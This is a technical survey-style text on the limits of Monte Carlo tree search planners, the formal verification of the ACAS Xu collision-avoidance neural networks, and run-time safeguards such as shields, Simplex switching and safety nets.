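Recent theorems cover more kinds of problem, but they often depend on quantities that a user doesn't know. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) proves convergence for problems with random transitions and explains how to calculate how many simulations are enough to give a nearly optimal result with a chosen probability. The calculation requires an estimate of the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other. Knowing this gap in advance would require much of the information that the search is meant to produce, and the gap can be very small.

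A planner with a proven convergence rate can also need a very large number of simulations. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves that a risk-averse planner's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations. The planner's exploration bonus, √(√N(s)/N(s,a)), has the same form as one for which Orseau and Munos proved a doubly exponential delay on the chain. Both results can hold because the rate leaves out a constant factor that can grow enormously with depth. The paper also finds that stronger risk aversion slows convergence. Risk aversion is an incomplete remedy for rare losses because it gives extra weight only to losses that appear in the simulations.

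*Agent-UCT* (2026) applies UCT to the workflows of AI agents and checks its main theorem in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. One lemma gives a number of choices after which the planner is guaranteed to have tried every option more than m times. With c = √2, no cost penalties and m = 10, this number is about 1.6 billion.

Extra simulations also can't remove errors in the function that evaluates new states. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026), which merges identical states so that the planner doesn't search them twice, includes this function's largest error, ε, in its finite-time bound. As in Singh and Yee's proof, such errors can make an action look as good as one whose value is up to 2γε higher.

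*Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence for continuous problems with random transitions, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) proves it for planning against the worst of a set of world models.

### Traps in chess

In a game, one bad move can give the opponent a forced win a few moves later. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) calls the resulting position a trap and defines its level as the depth of the opponent's winning strategy. Minimax search examines every line of play to a fixed depth and assumes that both sides choose their best moves, so it finds a level-k trap by looking k + 1 moves ahead.

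Such traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues examined 200 grandmaster games and found that after 47 moves, counting both sides, the player to move could fall into a shallow trap in about 12 per cent of them. In 200 games with some random moves, the figure reached 15 per cent. They consider such traps highly unlikely in Go, where the player with more territory wins.

They then gave UCT as much search effort as minimax needs to find the trap. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, the move into the trap should score −1. The results for four positions were:

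| Level of trap | UCT's estimate for its best move | UCT's estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move below its best move each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the margin was only about 0.01, even though only the trap move loses. More search didn't reliably help. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the traps and let it search ten times as many positions as minimax needed. It quickly identified the level-3 trap, but its estimates for deeper traps generally stayed above −0.15. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70 per cent of its time on positions more than five moves ahead, beyond the point where the game was lost.

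UCT averages the results of all the replies it has tried. If the opponent has 30 replies, of which one wins and the rest lead to even positions, trying each once gives an average of −0.03. This average is misleading because a competent opponent will always choose the winning reply. The estimate approaches −1 only after the planner has concentrated its simulations on that reply, and in a deeper trap it has to do this at several levels. In the rare-loss example, the average was the right quantity to estimate, but the samples missed part of it.

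These experiments used UCT without a learned policy to guide it, and AlphaZero later mastered chess with a tree search guided by a neural network. But strong play doesn't rule out such blind spots. Opponents trained to exploit strong Go programs have beaten them.

### When more search makes choices worse

In the early 1980s, researchers found artificial games in which minimax search chose worse moves the further it looked ahead, an effect called lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that UCT can exhibit it too.

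They generated games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. A setting called the critical rate gives the chance that an alternative to a chosen winning move loses the game. It ranges from 0, where no move is a mistake, to 1, where every alternative loses. For each combination of settings, they created 500 games and measured how often UCT found a correct first move with between 10 and 100,000 simulations.

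At a critical rate of 1, accuracy fell as the number of simulations rose, whatever the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly when each position had many moves and UCT explored a lot. At 0.5, it almost never happened.

The cause is again averaging. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, the share of won positions immediately after the first move is 100 per cent if that move wins and 0 if it loses. One move later the shares are 100 and 50 per cent, then 50 and 25, then 75 and 62.5. The difference halves with every move, so ten moves after the first it is about 0.1 percentage points. A planner that spreads its simulations evenly over a deep tree therefore gets almost the same average for both moves, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. With fewer simulations, it would average over early positions, where the difference is still large.

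Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this pathology must occur at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant is high enough. For 100 simulations, their condition requires a constant of about 330, whereas the usual value is about 1.4, but the pathology appeared at much lower values in the experiments. More exploration protects against the slow convergence on Coquelin and Munos's chain but can make the pathology worse.

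Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether this pathology occurs in real applications. Between 40 and 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled had an estimated critical rate above 0.9, but the rate varies during a game, and chess programs generally benefit from deeper search. UCT showed few signs of pathology in an older family of artificial games.

Search depth can also be a poor guide to search quality in language models that reason in text. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that models playing a board game looked fewer moves ahead than people, and that the stronger models gained mainly from considering more first moves.

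### What to check before trusting a planner

To have a 95 per cent chance of sampling an outcome with probability p, a planner needs about 3/p simulations that could produce it. With 10,000 simulations of an action, the chance falls below 95 per cent for outcomes rarer than about 1 in 3,300. Missing a loss of 10,000 at that probability can change the estimate by about 3. Only simulations that reach the state where the loss could happen count, and these may be a tiny share of the total if that state is several steps ahead. Designers should account for known disasters that are too rare for the search to find, either through importance sampling or by adding a constraint.

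Some planners report bounds on an action's value along with the estimate. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) uses the highest and lowest possible rewards to derive upper and lower bounds that hold whenever the search stops. In the rare-loss example, suppose the planner has explored only the good outcome, which has a known probability of 0.999. The remaining 0.001 could be worth anything from −10,000 to 1, so the value of the risky action lies between about −9 and 1. This range includes 0, the value of the safe action, so the bounds don't yet show that the risky action is better. Once the lower bound for one action exceeds the upper bounds for all the others, the planner can stop, because that action is provably the best under its model. A planner that can only draw samples, without access to the probabilities, can't calculate such bounds.

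Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the amount of search before deploying an agent widely. The test problems should resemble the real task and have known answers, and the plot should extend well below and above the number of simulations the deployed agent will use. A fall in quality at the largest amounts of search is a sign of pathology. A steep rise near the planned budget means a slower computer or a slightly longer task could make the agent fail, as in the building task, where 100 simulations were enough to complete every build but not to reach the goal.

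Users can also plant a trap in the simulator at a known depth and see whether the planner avoids it. An exhaustive search of the first few steps may be fast enough to run alongside the planner at every decision. With four actions and two possible results for each, three steps produce 512 branches. Searching them all would catch any violation of the specification within those steps that the simulator can represent.

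Finally, the user should compare the planner's predictions with the agent's actual results. If results are regularly worse than predicted, and running more simulations doesn't fix this, the fault is probably in the simulator or in the function that evaluates new states. These comparisons can reveal common errors fairly quickly, but revealing a one-in-a-thousand loss would take thousands of real decisions. Limits on how often the agent fails therefore require separate statistical tests.

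## Proving a learned aircraft collision-avoidance policy safe

A proof can cover the rare disasters that a planner relying on samples may miss. ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, is one of the most popular test cases for such proofs. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration started as a successor to the collision-avoidance equipment on large passenger aircraft. Many of the published proofs concern an early prototype in which small neural networks replace the original table of decisions.

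### From a score table to 45 networks

Every second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no action. The other four are left or right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The designers modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process whose state has seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

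The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for ACAS X* explains that the decision model assigns a large negative value to such an event and a small negative value to issuing an advisory. Solving the model gives a table of scores (Q-values), and the system follows the greedy policy.

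This table is already an approximation, because it covers only a grid of states and the system uses the nearest grid point for any other state. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank it by a factor of 180, removing states where the scores varied smoothly. The remaining 120 million states needed more than 2 gigabytes, but older certified aircraft computers could accept only about 120 megabytes.

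Julian and colleagues then trained a neural network to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes, about a thousandth of the space. Its typical error was about 5 per cent of the standard deviation of the scores. But the best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so small errors can change which one the network picks. When training minimised only the squared error, the network reproduced 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. The researchers therefore penalised an error more heavily if it lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, which increased the share to 90 to 94 per cent.

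The network was fifty times slower than the table, so 45 small networks replaced it, one for each combination of nine values for the time until vertical separation is lost and five previous advisories. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final set had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. If all encounters had equal weight, chance could easily explain this difference. An earlier set of 45 networks had 1.85, about a quarter more than the table.

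These averages don't show where the networks make their errors. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables 92 to 99 per cent of the time where the correct entry was "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 per cent of the time where it was a turn. Some of this disagreement may not be compression error, because the networks learned from a table with 120 million states, while these tables cover about 449 million.

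### Proving a property of one network

Researchers usually verify networks with five inputs, five output scores and six hidden layers of 50 nodes each. Each hidden node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A typical property to verify is that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away.

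A tiny network shows how a proof works. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output that adds them. The goal is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

A constraint solver searches for a violation, here an input that gives an output above 1.5. Each node is either active, passing on its sum, or inactive, giving 0. Once the solver has chosen a state for every node, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which the standard simplex method can solve. If the first node is active and the second inactive, the output equals x, which is at most 1, so there is no violation. The other three combinations allow no violation either, which proves the claim. If the claim had been that the output never exceeds 0.5, the solver would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.8.

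With 300 nodes, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive nodes, too many to try one by one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that postpones most of these choices. The solver gives each node one variable for its sum and another for its output, and at first allows the two to be inconsistent. It then fixes the inconsistencies one at a time, and considers a node's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to, which for many nodes is never. Katz and colleagues used the solver to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including that some of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so the solver can still take exponential time in the worst case.

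Bound propagation calculates a range for each node in turn. In the tiny network, both hidden nodes lie between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, but this range is too wide to prove the claim because the calculation ignores that the two hidden nodes cannot both be large at once. Splitting the input range in half solves the problem. For x between 0 and 1, the second node is always 0, so the output is at most 1, and the same argument works for the other half.

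Bound propagation is sound because the calculated range always contains the true one, so it never certifies an unsafe network as safe. But it isn't complete, so it may fail to settle a question. *DeepSafe* (2017) notes that Reluplex is both sound and complete. Bound propagation can also become complete if the verifier keeps splitting the problem, though the number of pieces may grow exponentially.

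Current tools use tighter linear bounds and choose better where to split. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) report in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that many tools now perform similarly on an ACAS Xu benchmark. On other learned policies, tools that use bound propagation, such as α,β-CROWN, increasingly outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grows. But these benchmarks are small control tasks with fully connected ReLU networks. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to verify because they aren't made of linear pieces and their outputs depend on long histories.

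Some questions still take a lot of computation to answer, even for small networks. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that violate a property of a related vertical-avoidance network. A probabilistic method took 0.3 seconds but covered only about 90 per cent of them, with a small error. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports that a branch-and-bound method ran out of time on every ACAS Xu network tested when used to bound the probability that the network violates a property.

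### Why correct outputs can still lead to a collision

All these proofs concern open-loop properties, which are claims about a single output of the policy. One such property for ACAS Xu requires a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy it by alternating between strong left and strong right turns. The heading would never change by more than 3 degrees, so the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder.

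A violation can also be harmless if the aircraft never reaches the state where it occurs. Boniol and colleagues checked the original tables against ten properties from the Reluplex work and found that four fail in at least one of the five tables. Researchers had therefore been proving properties of the networks that don't always hold for the tables the networks were supposed to imitate. These failures don't show whether the tables or the properties are wrong. Finding out whether they matter requires proving a closed-loop property, which covers how the policy and the aircraft affect each other over time.

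### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the prototype avoids collisions over its whole operating range. They assumed conditions that make collisions easier to avoid: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. If the system fails under these conditions, noise and slow reactions cannot be the cause.

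Their method has five steps:

1. Round the state before each network runs. At first, positions fall into 500-foot squares, speeds into bands of 100 feet per second and headings into bands of 1.5 degrees. The networks then receive only a finite set of inputs, so a computer can simply run them on each one.
2. Divide all possible collision states into small groups. With this rounding and every combination of speeds, headings and previous advisories, there are 1,267,200.
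3. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Then run the networks on those rounded states, and keep only the states where they give the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat this until no states remain or the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, which is where encounters begin.
5. If the search reaches such a starting state, simulate the encounter without rounding. If there is no collision, halve one of the rounding steps and search again.

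If every group runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe, because any path to a collision would pass through states the search kept, and the search would have followed it back to the start. With enough refinement, the method either proves the rounded system safe or finds a real collision in the original one. But the proof doesn't apply to the original networks, which might give a different advisory for the exact state than for the rounded one.

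The search usually found a real collision in the original system within a minute. In one case, the aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came within range, but it was flying too slowly to get out of the way. A longer range might have prevented this collision. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into danger.

Bak and Tran noticed that many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so they tried restricting the aircraft's own speed:

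| Own speed (feet per second) | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | Real collisions, usually within a minute |
| 950 to 1,000 | Real collision at 964.1 |
| 1,000 to 1,200 | Rounded system proved safe in about 32 minutes |

The proof used finer rounding, 250 feet for position and 50 feet per second for speed, and covered 3.7 million cases. However, it only covers speeds of about 680 to 820 miles per hour, which few unmanned aircraft reach. The method also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so the proof doesn't rule out a near-collision between checks. Bak and Tran say that standard techniques could extend the method to continuous time.

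Restricting the intruder to low speeds didn't make the system safe: in one collision, the intruder was flying at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before impact, its direction relative to the aircraft passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network received very different numbers and switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. A developer could search for other such jumps without closed-loop analysis by comparing the advisories on either side of the ±180-degree boundary.

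An earlier method proved a simpler horizontal system safe at fixed speeds, using 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or about two hours of processor time. The earlier method is slower, but it can give a more realistic guarantee because it can allow for sensor errors and pilots who respond slowly.

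Developers could also put the rounding step into the deployed system, so that the proof applies to that system. This would probably make the policy slightly worse, but it would let them verify networks of any size or type that have few inputs, because the method only needs to run the networks.

### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran also looked for collisions by simulating 1.5 million random encounters, the same number as in an earlier evaluation of the networks, and repeated this a hundred times. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch of 1.5 million had an average of 17.07 collisions. When the aircraft started at different heights and lost vertical separation later, the average was only 0.07, because a collision then required the right timing as well as the right path. At that rate, about 93 per cent of batches would contain no collisions, so an assessor who ran only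 one batch could easily conclude that the system was safe.

Simulation found collisions over a narrower range of speeds than the backward search did. At equal heights, none of the 150 million simulations produced a collision in which the aircraft's own speed exceeded 453 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. In the other setting, the highest own speeds were 343 for simulation and 964 for the search. Simulations steered towards failures, as in adaptive stress testing, may find more of these high-speed collisions.

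These figures don't estimate how often aircraft would collide in service, because Bak and Tran chose speeds and directions uniformly over the whole operating range. Julian and colleagues estimated the overall risk using encounters with sensor noise and varied geometries, but some of the resulting collisions may have been unavoidable or caused by the noise. Such evaluations often compare the number of collisions with and without the system, so a system can do well and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as this one did when it turned the aircraft back towards the intruder.

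### Proofs about a score table

Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their results don't show whether compression caused the collisions or whether the table would have failed too. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined the table for ACAS Xa, the version for manned aircraft, which tells pilots to climb or descend. The ACAS Xu networks imitate a different table.

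For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near mid-air collision. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and closing head-on at 1,000 feet per second. One receives an advisory to climb at 25 feet per second, and its pilot immediately accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate and gains 39 feet in that time. It takes another 2.4 seconds to gain the other 61 feet needed for a vertical separation of 100 feet. The other aircraft must still be at least 500 feet away at that point, so the advisory is safe only if the two are more than about 6,050 feet apart when the pilot receives it.

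The full model gives pilots up to five seconds to react, during which they may accelerate in the wrong direction. Jeannin and colleagues used a proof-checking program to show that, in the model, an aircraft given only safe advisories never has a near mid-air collision. The proof covers continuous motion and any number of new advisories. They wrote the safe regions in one form for the proof and another that a computer could easily compare with the table, and proved the two forms equivalent.

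Jeannin and colleagues found that parts of the table are provably safe, but that in other parts following the advisory could lead to a near mid-air collision. They reported these results to the developers. Some of the advisories that the method rejects wouldn't lead to a collision, because ACAS Xa would correct them in time with a later advisory. The model assumes perfect sensors and aircraft that don't turn, and the comparison covered the grid points but not the values that the system interpolates between them. Because the safe regions don't depend on the scores, developers can reuse them to check a new version of the table.

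### Bounding the probability of a collision

A worst-case proof is difficult when the aircraft can accelerate unpredictably. Some sequence of accelerations will probably lead to a collision, and the proof fails no matter how unlikely that sequence is. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of a collision. It uses VerticalCAS, a set of small open-source networks loosely modelled on the vertical part of ACAS X.

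They first divided the states into cells and used a network verifier to find every advisory that could occur anywhere in each cell. They then applied probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability that a system will ever reach an unsafe state. A cell that overlaps the collision zone gets a probability of 1. For any other cell c, the limit is

P(c) = the largest value, over all advisories possible in c, of Σ pᵢ × Mᵢ

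where the sum covers the possible outcomes of the next second, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and Mᵢ is the highest limit among the cells that this outcome could reach.

Suppose a cell allows two advisories. Under the first, there is an 80 per cent chance of reaching one of two cells, with limits of 0.01 and 0.02, and a 20 per cent chance of reaching a cell with a limit of 0.10. The calculation uses the worse of the first two cells, so the result is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. If the result for the second advisory is 0.05, the cell's limit is 0.05, the larger of the two results, even if the network gives that advisory in only a tiny part of the cell.

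The limit can therefore be too high but never too low, given the model. But these pessimistic choices accumulate over 40 seconds of flight. In a simplified version with a fixed vertical speed for the intruder, the first limit was 1, which is useless. Dividing the critical cells further lowered it to 0.0268, with about 12 million cells. For the full system, a calculation of about ten days on nine processor cores showed that the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. For aircraft that start in level flight, the limit was 0.0473.

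The 6 per cent chance of a collision is an upper limit for the worst starting state, where both aircraft are descending rapidly. It would be unacceptable if it applied to ordinary encounters. Katz, Julian and colleagues expect more computing time to lower this limit. Through the calculation, they also found an error in how they had generated the networks, which they might otherwise have missed.

The limit also depends on the model's probabilities. In the model, the intruder is equally likely each second to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. Five seconds of steady upward acceleration therefore has a probability of 1 in 243, although a real pilot who has started to climb may well continue. If the model underestimates how often dangerous manoeuvres happen, the true probability of a collision could be above the limit. The method also needs much more computation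 as the number of inputs grows, which makes it impractical for policies that act on camera images.

### Compressing the table without changing its decisions

The purpose of the networks was to save memory, so lossless compression of the tables would make the networks unnecessary. Boniol and colleagues converted the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram finds the advisory for a state through a series of yes-or-no tests on the 30 bits that describe the state. When different outcomes lead to the same remaining tests and results, the diagram stores that part only once. This saves a lot of space because neighbouring states often have the same advisory.

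Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8. Together, the five diagrams take about 12 megabytes, well below the 120 that Julian and colleagues considered acceptable. The networks are smaller, at about 0.5 megabytes per table. But adding a safety net, which stores the table's advisories for states where the networks are unreliable, would raise that to at least 65 megabytes. On a desktop computer, the diagrams were faster than the networks, averaging 0.45 microseconds per decision compared with 1.58.

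Boniol and colleagues also checked properties by building a diagram of the states that a property covers and intersecting it with the states where the table gives a forbidden advisory. If the intersection is empty, the property holds at every grid point. Otherwise, the intersection contains the counterexamples. This also works for properties that relate two inputs. For example, they proved that all five tables advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder follows from a certain distance directly behind and is no faster than the aircraft.

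However, the diagrams store only the winning advisory, so they can handle only one intruder. With several intruders, the system has to combine the scores for each. Julian and colleagues explain that it also needs scores when its sensors are uncertain, because it then averages them over several possible states. Storing the scores would make the diagrams much larger.

An exact copy of the table also keeps any faults in the table. Boniol and colleagues proved only open-loop properties, which don't show that an aircraft following the tables will avoid collisions. It may be possible to adapt Bak and Tran's search to the tables. A table already rounds every state to a grid point, so the rounded system and the real one could be the same, and a proof would then apply directly to the table.

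### The prototype and systems in service

Boniol and colleagues describe the ACAS Xu tables as certified and in operation. The collisions that Bak and Tran found came from networks that imitate an early version of those tables, so they are not evidence that aircraft using the current tables have the same fault. Some other studies are even further from the operational system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the open-source horizontal and vertical networks as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes.

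Bak and Tran also ran the networks on their own, whereas the full system adjusts the scores before it issues an advisory. Julian and colleagues describe one adjustment that discourages the system from ending a strong turn too early. Such adjustments could prevent some of the collisions or cause new ones, so a manufacturer that wanted to rely on a closed-loop proof would have to repeat it for the final software that includes them.

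## Limiting the harm a wrong estimate can do

A proof about a learned policy covers only the verified version, so developers have to repeat the proof whenever they retrain the policy. They can instead leave the policy unverified and restrict what its choices can lead to. Such a restriction can hold however bad the agent's utility estimates are, but its strength depends on something else, such as a world model, a backup controller or a record of how trusted people act.

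### Shields

A shield is a run-time component that replaces actions that violate a specification. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield in advance from the specification and a simplified world model that allows for everything the environment might do. They treat the task as a game against the environment and find the states from which the agent can keep to the specification forever, whatever the environment does. At run time, the shield blocks any action that could take the agent outside these states.

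Suppose the office robot is heading down a corridor towards a flight of stairs. At each step it raises or lowers its speed by one, or keeps it the same, and then moves as many squares as its speed, up to three. The designer first marks as unsafe every state in which the robot has fallen, and in each later round adds the states from which every action leads to an unsafe state.

| Speed | 0 squares left | 1 square left | 2 squares left | 3 squares left |
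|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Unsafe (round 1) | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Unsafe (round 1) | Unsafe (round 1) | Unsafe (round 2) | Safe |

At speed 3 with two squares left, braking takes the robot to the last square at speed 2. It hasn't fallen yet, but it will at the next step, so the calculation finds the speed-3 state only in the second round. A third round adds nothing, so the calculation ends.

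Now suppose the robot has five squares left at speed 2, and its value function favours speeding up. The shield blocks that action because it would leave the robot at speed 3 with two squares left. Staying at speed 2 would leave three squares, which is safe. A rule that checks only the next step would let the robot speed up, and it would fall two steps later. A list of forbidden tool calls for a software agent is a rule of this kind.

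Bak and Tran's search for aircraft collisions also worked backwards, but it followed only the advisory the networks gave in each state. A shield's designer considers every action, so the result applies to any policy, including one that is still learning.

The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement also works with an already trained policy that takes no account of the shield. If the agent ranks several actions, the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. The shield has to stay in place after training because the agent may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

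Specifications can also refer to the past. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Up to two litres can flow in per second, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game for this example has 602 states.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never violates the specification and never runs out of safe actions, if the world model covers everything the environment does and the agent starts in a safe state. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits both the model and the observations so far could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did next.

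In a simulated driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. A shield can still affect how well the agent learns. In a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, the only version that found the best path was the one in which the agent ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty for those the shield blocked.

### When the shield's world model is wrong

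Suppose the corridor floor is wet, and each attempt to brake has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the speed unchanged. At speed 3 with three squares left, which the shield counts as safe, the robot now falls 27 per cent of the time even if it brakes at every step. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a dry floor, where braking always works.

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield gives no protection after an observation that contradicts the world model. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the game used to construct it counts a contradicting observation as a win for the agent, and the shield allows every action from then on. A designer could instead use that observation to trigger an emergency stop.

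Including brake failures in the model can make the shield too strict, because a worst-case model treats a one-in-ten failure and a one-in-a-billion failure alike. If the model allows the brakes to fail every time, no moving state is safe, and the shield never lets the robot leave its dock.

Probabilistic shields avoid this by setting a limit on risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields based on the lowest probability of disaster the agent can still achieve, and compares several thresholds. In the wet corridor, a threshold of 1 per cent would allow speed 1 with one square left, because the robot falls only if the brakes fail twice in a row. With no squares left, one failure makes it fall, so the risk is 10 per cent and the shield blocks any action leading there.

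Small risks add up if the shield applies its threshold to each decision separately. A robot with a 1 per cent risk of falling on each of 100 journeys has a 63 per cent chance of falling at least once. A designer who wants to limit the risk over a year therefore has to divide that limit among all the decisions the robot will make in that year.

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the software generates the world model from the code of a simulated grid world, so users don't have to write or inspect it. This works well in a simulation, where the code defines how the environment behaves. For a real corridor, someone still has to check that the model matches the physical space.

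The shield also needs accurate information about the agent's current state. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on Seaquest, a submarine video game, where the agent received only the screen image but the shield read its inputs directly from the simulator. A physical robot has no simulator to read from, so its shield must rely on measurements. If the shield measures three squares to the stairs when only two remain, it can allow a move that puts the robot in an unsafe state.

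Once the robot is in an unsafe state, for example because somebody pushed it, the shield has no safe action left to select, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robot should do. If the robot is moving at speed 3 with two squares left, braking can't prevent the fall, but the robot goes over the edge at speed 1 instead of speed 3.

### How large a problem a shield can handle

The computation a shield requires depends on the specification and the world model, not on the size of the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues computed each of their grid-world shields in two seconds or less. The world model can leave out everything irrelevant to the specification. An office robot may have 430 billion states, but a shield that keeps it out of a closed laboratory may need only the robot's location and whether the laboratory is closed, or ten states if there are five locations.

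Each feature that matters multiplies the number of possible states. In a 15 × 9 grid, a robot and one person can occupy 18,225 combinations of squares, while a robot and four people can occupy about 45 billion.

Marzari and colleagues reported in 2026 that researchers had demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete problems. The two environments in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* are also grid worlds, so they don't show that the method works at a larger scale.

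For continuous systems, engineers can use a control barrier function, which assigns a number to each state and defines the safe states as those where the number is at least zero. A run-time check then rejects or changes any action that would take the number below zero. This gives strong guarantees if engineers can derive the function from known physics. If they have to train a neural network to represent it, they must verify that network too, and Marzari and colleagues observe that this moves the work of verification to the network without removing it.

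### Handing over to a simple controller

The Simplex arrangement, from control engineering, combines a high-performing but unverified controller with a simple, verified one. Engineers work out the states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. A switch hands control to the simple controller before the unverified one can take the system outside those states, and may hand it back once the system is far enough inside them again.

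Suppose the verified controller in the dry corridor needs one step to react before it brakes. At speed 3, it travels three squares while reacting and another three while braking, so it must take over with at least six squares left. A shield could leave the learned policy in charge until three were left. Simplex therefore loses more utility than the shield, because it intervenes earlier and then lets the simple controller drive for a while.

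In return, the engineers have to analyse only one simple controller instead of every action in every state, so Simplex can be practical for systems too large for a shield. But like a shield, it needs an accurate world model, so it would also fail on the wet floor. It also needs a backup that is safe in the current situation. Stopping to wait for help is an option for a robot in a corridor but not for an aircraft in flight.

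### Safety nets

A safety net corrects a neural network's output wherever it differs from the decision table that the network replaces. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests the method on simplified horizontal and vertical collision-avoidance systems. After training the networks, the developers run them on every state in the table and store the correct advisory for each state a network gets wrong. In use, the system looks up the current state in the stored list and runs the network only if the state isn't there.

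| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Time per decision on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

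The combined system gives the same advisory as the table in every state the table contains, however bad the networks are. A worse network only makes the list of corrections longer. The system issues only one advisory per second, so speed isn't a problem, but memory can be. The vertical system needs 223 MiB, although a more compact format would reduce that to an estimated 20 MiB.

The guarantee doesn't extend to states between the table's grid points. The system rounds such states to the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between scores. An earlier safety net had a proof of agreement over continuous regions, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time until vertical separation is lost.

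A safety net does not check whether an advisory leads to a collision, so one built on the ACAS Xa table would preserve the unsafe advisories that Jeannin and colleagues found in that table. A shield would replace such an advisory if the shield's specification ruled out the collision and a safe alternative existed.

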